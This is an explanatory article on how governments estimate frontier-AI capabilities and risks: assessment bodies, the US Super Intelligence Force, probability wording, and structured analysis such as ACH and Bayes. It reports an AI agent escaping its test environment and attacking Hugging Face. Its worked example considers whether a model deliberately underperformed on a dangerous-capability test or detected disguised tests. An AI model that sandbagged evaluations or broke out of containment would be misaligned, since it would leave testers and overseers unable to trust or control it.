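# How governments can assess frontier AI: structured analysis, outside experts and recorded dissent

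## What an official estimate of AI is and who produces it

An official estimate of AI is a reasoned judgement in which one or more governments commit to a view on something nobody can observe directly, such as what a skilled criminal could do with a model or how far a rival state's laboratories will have got in two years. Governments have long made such estimates of foreign armies and weapons programmes, and now also make them of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The producers include intelligence staffs, testing laboratories and committees that exist for a few months. An assessment body is any government or intergovernmental unit that issues judgements on AI capabilities or risks for decision-makers.

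Official estimates range from long reports to single sentences. On 3 December 2026, US officials met six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced afterwards that the participants had "reiterated the government's assessment" on cryptography, which was that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The quoted words give no probability or evidence and do not identify which office made the judgement. They are still an estimate, because no test can show by itself whether a discovery threatens anyone.

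### Evaluation, estimate, recommendation

Official reports tend not to distinguish between evaluations, estimates and policy recommendations. In an invented version of the cryptography case, a government laboratory gives a frontier model a week of computing time and a weakened version of a common cipher. The model breaks the cipher, and mathematicians confirm that the attack works. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model does under stated conditions. Officials then reason that the full-strength cipher is far harder to break, that few criminals could pay for the computing, and that the discovery therefore poses no immediate and widespread threat. This is an estimate. Finally, a minister accepts advice to replace the cipher on the existing ten-year schedule, and that advice is a policy recommendation.

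The estimate can be wrong even if the evaluation is sound. Perhaps the model would have broken the full cipher with better tools, or with a month instead of a week. Capability elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the best a model can do, and when that effort is weak, an accurate test result can support an estimate that is too low.

The recommendation can also be wrong even when the estimate is right. A foreign intelligence service can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the cipher is broken. Medical files and informants' names need to stay secret for decades, so a ten-year schedule may be far too slow even if officials were correct that nothing bad would happen this year.

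A bad estimate can lead to good advice. Officials who wrongly believed that the cipher was about to be broken would replace it early, and they would be glad they had. Anyone who judged their report by the outcome would wrongly credit the estimate. Readers can avoid this mistake only if they can see where the test result stops and the inference starts. Testers can then answer for the result and analysts for the inference, but elected officials should decide how much money and disruption a given risk is worth. By long convention, intelligence analysts in Washington and London have not recommended policy.

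### Who can see what

The US National Intelligence Council works under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgement coordinated among the agencies. In Britain the Joint Intelligence Organisation, part of the Cabinet Office, does similar work for the Joint Intelligence Committee. Staff at both can draw on intercepted messages and agents' reports, which helps them assess a Chinese developer's plans or a foreign intelligence service's interest in stealing a model. They are less well placed to judge the leading American models, because American law restricts what the intelligence agencies may collect on American companies and neither organisation is a testing laboratory.

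Technical institutes are in the opposite position. The UK AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, test models directly by giving them tasks. Their staff cannot see what a developer declines to share. The American arrangement, for example, began as a voluntary promise by companies to share details of their models. Testing a model also does not show who will use it or what defences they will face.

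CAISI also shows that an institute needs more than technical access. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

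Its independence is in doubt too. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed people and they differ in detail, but both describe an effort to have CAISSI officials report to the White House. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could be right. But without published test results the critics' worry is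 harder to dismiss, because nobody outside can compare what the testers found with what officials announce.

Scientific panels work mostly from the open literature. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the best-known example, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel of its own. The panels' members have a wider range of expertise than the staff of any government office, and anyone can check their references. But the panels see little of what companies or states keep secret, and their reports take a long time to draft, which is a handicap when the subject changes within months.

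A temporary task force borrows officials who already have authority over agencies, so it can get information and action quickly. It usually has little analytic staff of its own and ends unless somebody extends it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States currently relies on a body of this last sort. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October 2026 President Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

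The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That makes the report due on 12 February 2027. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Three committees will do much of the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists them as reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility; the president's science advisers will write a separate report on risk. The task force also plans to consult AI developers, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, NDTV reported, citing a White House account of the meeting.

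A report with that scope will contain both estimates and recommendations, and some of the recommendations seem to have come first. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* says officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave industry as the primary vehicle for managing risks. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That estimate is contestable because it depends on what a rival would do with a lead and how many accidents a race would cause. It is also a reason for going faster, given by the man who will chair the assessment. This doesn't show that the report will be wrong, but readers should ask of each judgement in it whether the authors could have written the opposite.

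The political objections have been about authority more than analysis. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce concrete protections or publicity, Hindustan Times reported. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report breaches and hacks to the government. Participants in the first meeting did not consider any new laws or rules.

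Since then the force has mostly dealt with reporting and compliance. On 12 November it discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. CNA reported that at the 3 December meeting the companies, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts work on 31 December will have six weeks before the force's report is due, so the report can hardly be based on audits.

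Some in Congress would rather give part of the job to the intelligence council. The China AI Threat Assessment Act would require the Director of National Intelligence to produce a National Intelligence Estimate on AI systems that entities in the People's Republic of China develop or deploy. The bill was introduced in the House on 18 December 2025 with a single Republican co-sponsor. *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no later action. Intelligence agencies are well placed to collect information on Chinese systems, but the threat those systems pose depends partly on how they compare with American ones, and for that comparison the council would need evidence from CAISI or the companies.

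### An example question

Here is a question that any of these bodies might plausibly face:

*By the end of 2028, will AI systems at any developer complete, without human direction, research projects that take a skilled team months?*

The answer matters because building AI is itself research. If AI systems can carry out whole research projects, a developer could set thousands of copies to work on the next system, and progress might become too fast for any rule that assumes a human pace, including annual reviews and 120-day task forces. A government that expects this would want testing staff and incident reporting in place well before 2028. If it prepares and the change doesn't come, it will have spent money for little benefit and perhaps held back a useful industry.

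The obvious measurement to start from is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours on 1 January 2027 and that the figure doubles every four months. Three months of one person's work is roughly 500 hours, which is five doublings away. Models would reach it in 20 months, about four months before the end of 2028. If the figure doubles every six months instead, they would take 30 months and miss that date.

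The question, however, is about a team. Four people working for three months put in about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away. Even at the faster pace, that would take 28 months and fall after the date in question. It is unclear whether a team's hours should be added up at all, since four people work partly in parallel and spend part of their time explaining things to each other.

So a modest change in the assumed trend, or in how one word is read, reverses the answer. The arithmetic also leaves out other difficulties. Research projects often lack the clear instructions and scoring method that test tasks usually have. "Any developer" includes Chinese companies, and it also covers models that a company has built and shown to nobody. If a person picks the topic and reads a summary every Friday, two honest analysts could disagree about whether the system worked without human direction.

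### From question to revision

Assessment bodies differ in their habits, but an estimate that answered this question would go through roughly the following steps.

1. Question and terms of reference. Somebody with a decision to make asks, and the staff write down what the words mean, what period they cover and when the answer is due. For the 2028 question they would have to fix the size of a team and say what a person may do before it counts as direction. If they skip this, the later steps produce disagreement about language that looks like disagreement about AI.

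2. Evidence. Staff collect evaluations, published research, company disclosures and any intelligence on foreign developers, and they list what is missing. Here a great deal depends on the companies' candour. After an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in summer 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, AI firms disclosed a series of other breakouts. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, they often did so weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have since warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

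3. Staff draft. One analyst or a small group turns the evidence into a judgement, with a likelihood (how probable the event is) and a confidence (how well the evidence and reasoning support that likelihood). In the 2028 case this is where somebody has to choose a doubling time, and where a choice can easily slip in without a reason attached.

4. Coordination among agencies. Representatives of other agencies go through the draft, sometimes line by line. A testing centre might object that the drafters have read too much into one result; a defence agency might know of a foreign project that the drafters missed. The process catches mistakes. It also rewards wording vague enough for everybody to accept, unless an agency that still disagrees can print its own view.

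5. Outside review. Readers from beyond the staff look for errors and for assumptions that insiders share. On AI, many of the best-informed readers work for the companies under assessment.

6. Release. The head of the body approves the text and sends it to whoever asked, often in a classified version with a shorter public one. The separation between estimate and policy is easy to lose at this point, because the people who write the public version may also have a policy to defend. The December sentence on cryptography reached the public inside a White House statement about its accord with the companies.

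7. Revision. Staff reopen the estimate when a new model appears or an expected event fails to happen. This takes an institution that outlives the document. If the Super Intelligence Force answered the 2028 question in February 2027, somebody would have to look after the answer for almost two years. Its charter, Hindustan Times reported, allows for an extension or for a transfer of its functions to a government agency, and unless officials use one of those options nobody at the force will be left to correct its report.

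## Likelihood and confidence: how an estimate is worded

An analyst's judgement has to include both a likelihood, which is how probable an event or state of affairs is, and a confidence level, which is how well supported that likelihood is. Readers often confuse the two.

Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, because one more head would move the observed rate only to 50.05%. A minister might ask whether a foreign developer's model, which nobody outside the company has used, can break into a bank's network unaided. An analyst with almost nothing to go on might also say 50%, but a single test could change that estimate greatly. If nine in ten capable models pass the test and only one in ten incapable models do, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to 90% if the model passes and to 10% if it fails. The analyst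 should therefore report 50% with low confidence.

The two figures justify the same bet if the minister has to act this afternoon. If she can wait a week, a test of the model could settle the matter, while she will learn almost nothing from more tosses of the coin. So a confidence level helps her decide whether to gather more evidence, but she shouldn't use it to discount the estimate. If she hears "90%, low confidence" and lowers the figure to 60%, she counts the weakness of the evidence twice, because an honest estimate of 90% already allows for it.

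The official definitions are close to this. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), confidence reflects the "soundness and stability" of the foundations of a likelihood. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Because frontier AI is complex and volatile, that last criterion will lower many ratings even when the evidence is good. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, allows analysts to base confidence on the logic behind a judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic.

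ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader could take a sentence such as "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely. American estimates had long been careless with confidence language. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used such language without explaining it. Two years later Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty and confidence properly.

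### "Serious possibility"

Words for likelihood have long caused misunderstanding. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a case from March 1951, when he sat on the board that oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates. One estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members and found that they had all agreed to the wording with different odds in mind, from about 20% to about 80%.

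The second discovery troubled Kent more than the first. The board members' estimates ranged from 20% to 80%, so the board had not reached a judgement, and its members had not noticed because of how the estimate was worded.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of five terms. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. They had started with eleven terms but cut the number because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and ruled that it must never take an adjective. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and nagged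 people instead.

### Two official scales

The US and British governments now both have a chart that matches likelihood terms to probability ranges. ODNI allows analysts two sets of terms for the same ranges. The table shows the more common set beside the British probability yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
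| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and few ministers would think the two phrases mean the same thing. The British phrase also breaks Kent's rule about adjectives. The British yardstick has no term for exactly 50%, so an analyst could not use it to describe the odds for the fair coin.

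Adjacent ranges on the American scale share an endpoint, so a judgement of 80% could take either of two terms. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, which suits approximate figures but leaves 37% with no obvious term. Both scales are too coarse for low probabilities. On the British scale, a 4% chance and a 1-in-1,000 chance are both "remote", although the first is 40 times the second, and the American scale stops at 1%. If a harm could kill very many people, a government would want to know whether its chance was 4% or 1 in 1,000.

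### What readers make of the words

A chart helps only if readers use it, and the experiments on this are fairly discouraging. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has its own scale, on which "likely" means above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how lay readers understood such statements, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the term, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better. The pattern was much the same in every language.

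The best evidence on the American intelligence scale comes from *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, highest and best figure they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to the official table, a third could see the numerical range by moving the mouse over the term, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

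The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and ODNI means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the linked table, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people who could click on the table did.

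Even when the range was printed next to the word, almost one in five best guesses fell outside it. Participants' interpretations also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for the positive terms, which is a problem for officials who mostly write about unlikely dangers. The participants were volunteers, over half of them Australian, and a minister's staff might read more carefully. But Kent's colleagues were professionals who had gone over the text closely, and they did no better.

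### Rounding and false precision

Replacing numerical probabilities with words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, in which people assign probabilities to future events and are later scored on their accuracy. When the researchers rounded the forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, accuracy consistently fell.

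An invented example shows how the loss arises. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 57% chance and the forecaster says so, her expected score is 0.245. If an editor changes 57% to "likely" and the reader takes the middle of the American range for that word, 67.5%, the expected score rises by under 5%, to 0.256. If the event instead has a 1-in-1,000 chance and the editor writes "almost no chance", which the reader takes as 3%, the expected score nearly doubles. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in forecasts of mass killing, that precision helped especially with very rare events.

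The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they convey false precision. The UK government says it prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and "55%" would look as if they did. The objection has some merit, because people who put figures on their hunches tend to be overconfident when researchers check them against what happened, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* recounts.

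But using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent overconfidence. An analyst who says "highly likely" when she should say "likely" has made the same mistake as one who says 85% instead of 65%, and hers is harder to catch and correct. She can give a range if a single figure looks too exact, and state low confidence if the evidence is thin. Vague words can also be misread. Friedman and colleagues quote a history of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion in which General Gray, years afterwards, still regretted not insisting on figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the plan's chances "fair", and he thought the misreading of that word was one of the key misunderstandings in the whole project.

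Officials can get used to numbers, too. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that from 2004 to 2011 printed a score out of ten after each verbal term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because the figures looked like scientific measurements, but they came to accept them. According to the analyst who ran the trial, staff also paid more attention to the judgements.

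The rounding study's findings may not fully apply to AI, because tournament questions have clear answers that arrive fairly soon and contestants get practice. Nobody has shown that an analyst can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance when the subject is a model she has never seen. She can probably tell 30% from 70%, though, and the phrase "serious possibility" doesn't convey even that difference. On the present evidence, assessment bodies should print each likelihood word with its range in brackets, which adds only a few characters.

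### The British reports on AI and cyber attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two assessments of AI that use the yardstick. In one, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and that more advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%.

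The reader also has to notice that the NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI that transforms society. It gave no probability for one. Suppose the chance of advanced uses was 30% without a breakthrough and 90% with one, and that a breakthrough had a 20% chance. The overall chance would be 42%, and the wording would change from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility". The NCSC did say that the assumption should be kept under review.

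A table in the same report rates how much AI will help different kinds of attacker, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", but does not define these grades. The entry for malware and other tools used by the most capable states is "realistic possibility of uplift", which is a likelihood, whereas every other entry gives a size. The NCSC's press release also changed some of the report's wording. The report said that easier access for novice criminals would "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat, while the press release said AI was "expected to increase" it.

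In May 2025 the NCSC judged, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and one in three, which is high enough for a bank or a hospital to prepare for, though many readers will have taken the word as reassurance. The wording also leaves unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself and what makes an attack "advanced". When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, nobody could have told from the NCSC's wording alone whether that attack counted.

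Five of the report's six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly". One is that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade. It is hard to imagine what would prove this false, so the reader learns very little from a likelihood of 95%.

Neither published report has confidence ratings. This is odder in the second report, because the government had published its guidance on such ratings only six weeks earlier. Without a rating, readers cannot tell whether "unlikely to 2027" was based on extensive tests and good intelligence or on a few experts' impressions, so they cannot judge how readily to abandon the estimate because of one new model.

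### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, six officials from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed a joint statement. The American version, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), said that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. It added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

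They gave no likelihood or confidence level. They did not say who does the anticipating, an omission Kent complained of in analysts who wrote "appears" and "seems" without adding "to us". They also did not say what the industry expects, so nobody can check whether a model has exceeded those expectations. "Months" could mean three or twenty. Later they also used the word in a separate claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

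Readers filled the gaps differently. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the leading restricted models to become broadly available to the public within the year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), told its clients that advanced models were "likely to increase cyber risk" over the coming months. The agencies' text contains neither the event and deadline that CyberScoop reported nor the gradual rise that the law firm described.

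The signatories may not have meant to issue an estimate. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), presented the text as an appeal to organisations to act, and most of it is advice: install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, rehearse for breaches. Much of that advice is worth following whether the chance of a sudden jump in AI hacking is 20% or 80%. But a company director cannot use the statement to decide whether to replace an expensive old system this year or in three years, because that decision depends on the odds and the date. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, signed the statement, though his own analysts say they use the yardstick every time they make a judgement or prediction.

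### Wording the example question

The analyst can now estimate how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to do research projects that take a skilled team months. Suppose she accepts the illustrative trend of a doubling every four months. That puts such projects within reach a few months before or after that date, depending on whether the team members' hours are added together. She raises her estimate because developers may have better models than any the testers have seen. She then lowers it to 35% because growth may be slower than the trend and real research is untidy.

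That is "unlikely" on both official scales. Kent warned, however, that "unlikely" makes a 30% chance of something important sound more remote than the writer intends, so she prints the odds as well, and keeps the confidence level out of the sentence with the likelihood:

> It is unlikely (20–45%, with a best estimate of 35%) that by 31 December 2028 an AI system at any developer will have completed a research project that would take four skilled people three months, with no human decisions between the choice of topic and the finished result. Our confidence in this judgement is low. We have extended a trend from short tasks with clear scoring to long projects without it, and we have not seen developers' unreleased models. If the time horizon doubles every six months instead of every four, the trend does not reach a project of this length by that date, even on our most generous reading of the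 question. Trials of current systems on research projects of several weeks would do most to raise our confidence, and they could change our estimate substantially in either direction.

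## Structured techniques for staff analysts

The analyst who put the chance of months-long AI research projects at 35% did most of her reasoning in her head, so readers cannot tell how much weight she gave each reason. A structured analytic technique is a fixed written procedure that makes an analyst's assumptions, alternatives and inferences visible.

American intelligence analysts long treated structured techniques as optional. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). Congress made the techniques compulsory in 2004, and Britain adopted similar reforms.

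The reformers wanted to protect analysts from some common errors in thinking. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, names four. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as when an official who thinks AI progress is slowing remembers only the disappointing models. Mirror imaging is assuming that others will act as one's own side would, such as expecting a Chinese laboratory to delay a risky model because an American one did. Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first information one receives, such as an early test result, even after better results arrive. Groupthink is going along with the group's view, so that colleagues who notice an official's mistake don't point it out.

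The US government's guide sorts the techniques into three groups. Analysts use diagnostic techniques to lay out the assumptions and logic behind a judgement. They use contrarian techniques to challenge the current view, for example by having two teams argue for rival conclusions. They use imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and scenario writing, to look for possibilities nobody has considered.

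### Four short procedures

In a key assumptions check, analysts list what must be true for their judgement to hold and then examine each item. One CIA paper that Artner and colleagues reviewed did this for four assumptions behind a widely held view. For each assumption, it covered the evidence for and against, what was unknown, what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. That last question is especially useful for AI, because an estimate that relies on outsiders' tests of released models assumes that developers have nothing much better in-house, which can stop being true without anyone noticing.

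Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and look for at regular intervals. For the 2028 question, one indicator might be that a developer documents a three-week research project that an AI system finished with no human decisions along the way. "Growing autonomy" would be too vague, because nobody could say on a given day whether it had happened. Artner and colleagues found several published indicators that were probably too general to detect. They also warn that analysts draw indicators from past cases, which may not resemble the next one.

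In a premortem, the head of a team asks everyone to suppose, before an estimate goes out, that it has failed. Each member then writes down, alone, how it happened. For example, officials judged that AI companies' discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a premortem, they could have imagined that a year later criminals had used one of those discoveries to read a bank's traffic. Somebody might then have written that the attack worked much better on old equipment, and that nobody had asked how many banks still used it. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

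In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to build the strongest case against the draft. If the draft puts a foreign developer a year behind the American leaders, the advocate might argue that the developer has held back its best model and tuned its public one to run cheaply. The procedure takes little effort, but it may help less than it appears to. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in the view being challenged. A team that has rebutted someone playing a role may conclude that no serious objection exists, which is one reason researchers distinguish role-played dissent from sincere dissent.

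### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known diagnostic technique and the one researchers have tested most. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) divides the work into eight steps, which *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) summarizes roughly as follows.

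1. List all the hypotheses. More than about seven become unmanageable.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and go along each row asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Go down the columns and draw a tentative conclusion, trying to refute each hypothesis rather than to prove it.
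6. Ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or have another explanation.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer recommended a group with different perspectives for the first step, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and nobody can choose an answer that isn't on the list. In the third step, an analyst who takes one hypothesis at a time can easily gather support for her favourite and stop. If she instead takes one item of evidence at a time and works along the row, she has to ask whether it supports the rival hypotheses just as well.

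In the usual scoring, analysts give each cell a number from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative numbers in each column. They favor the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. They ignore the positive numbers because evidence that supports one hypothesis often supports others too. A patient's fever fits influenza, but it also fits malaria and dozens of other illnesses, so a doctor learns much less from it than from a reliable negative test for influenza.

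### A low score on a dangerous-capability test

Suppose a government institute tests whether a frontier model can break into a company's network without help, and the model completes only 12% of the tasks. The staff consider four explanations. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have elicited its capabilities poorly. The test may be faulty, for instance because the scoring program rejects correct answers. Or the model may have underperformed deliberately. More than one explanation could be true, so the staff treat each as a claim about the main reason for the low score.

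They have five items of evidence, all invented here, and score them like this:

| Evidence | Lacks the ability | Weak elicitation | Faulty test | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model completes 12% of the tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A second team with better tools and an extra month gets only 14% | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled people complete most of the tasks, and the scoring program accepts their answers | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
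| The model does well at ordinary work that needs similar skills | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model does no better when the same tasks look like routine work | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total of negative scores | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The first row doesn't help staff choose between the hypotheses, since all of them explain a low score. Staff should delete it at the fourth step, even though a press release would lead with it. The second and third rows separate the hypotheses best. If weak elicitation were the main problem, better tools and more time should have helped a good deal, and if the scoring program were broken, it should have rejected the skilled people's answers too. The last two rows are less helpful, because skill at ordinary work may not carry over to break-ins, and a model may detect a test even when the testers disguise it.

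The staff end up with a tie between the hypothesis that the model can't do the tasks and the hypothesis that it can but is hiding it. These are the two answers a minister would most want to tell apart. In the eighth step, the staff try to break the tie by looking for evidence they would expect under one hypothesis but not the other.

The sixth step shows how fragile the result is. If somebody discovered that a technician had corrected the format of the skilled people's answers before the program scored them, the −2 under "faulty test" would become a 0, and the faulty test would move from joint last to the single most likely explanation.

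### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule gives a more exact way to do the same job. An analyst who is comparing two hypotheses takes the odds she gave them before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not discriminate between hypotheses, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence shifts the odds.

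To apply this to the matrix, suppose each item has a 90% chance of turning up under a hypothesis it fits, 30% where the matrix has −1 and 10% where it has −2. The second team's failure then has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% ÷ 10%) in favour of lack of ability over weak elicitation. The model's success at ordinary work has a ratio of one-third (30% ÷ 90%). The remaining rows have a ratio of 1, so the evidence as a whole triples the odds of lack of ability relative to weak elicitation. If the staff began by thinking lack of ability three times as likely as weak elicitation, they should now think it nine times as likely.

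The full calculation needs starting probabilities for all four hypotheses. Suppose the staff start with 60% for lack of ability, 20% for weak elicitation, 15% for a faulty test and 5% for deliberate underperformance. The evidence changes these to about 78%, 9%, 6.5% and 6.5%. Lack of ability and deliberate underperformance were tied under ACH, but this calculation makes lack of ability 12 times as likely.

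The matrix has no place for starting probabilities. Nobody knows how often models underperform on purpose, so a defender of ACH could fairly call the 5% a guess. But leaving out the starting probabilities also involves a guess, one hidden from the reader, because it has the same effect as setting all four at 25%. Both leading hypotheses then come out at 37.5%.

Heuer's rule about ignoring support has some basis in probability. Each item of evidence multiplies a hypothesis's score by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. That chance is at most 1, so no score ever rises, and the leading hypothesis is the one whose score falls least. (The negative numbers in the matrix work rather like the logarithms of these chances, which are never above zero.) But ACH treats every degree of "consistent" alike. If an item of evidence has a 90% chance under one hypothesis and a 50% chance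 under another, an analyst may well call it consistent with both and leave it out of the score. Four independent items of that kind together favour the first hypothesis by more than 10 to 1.

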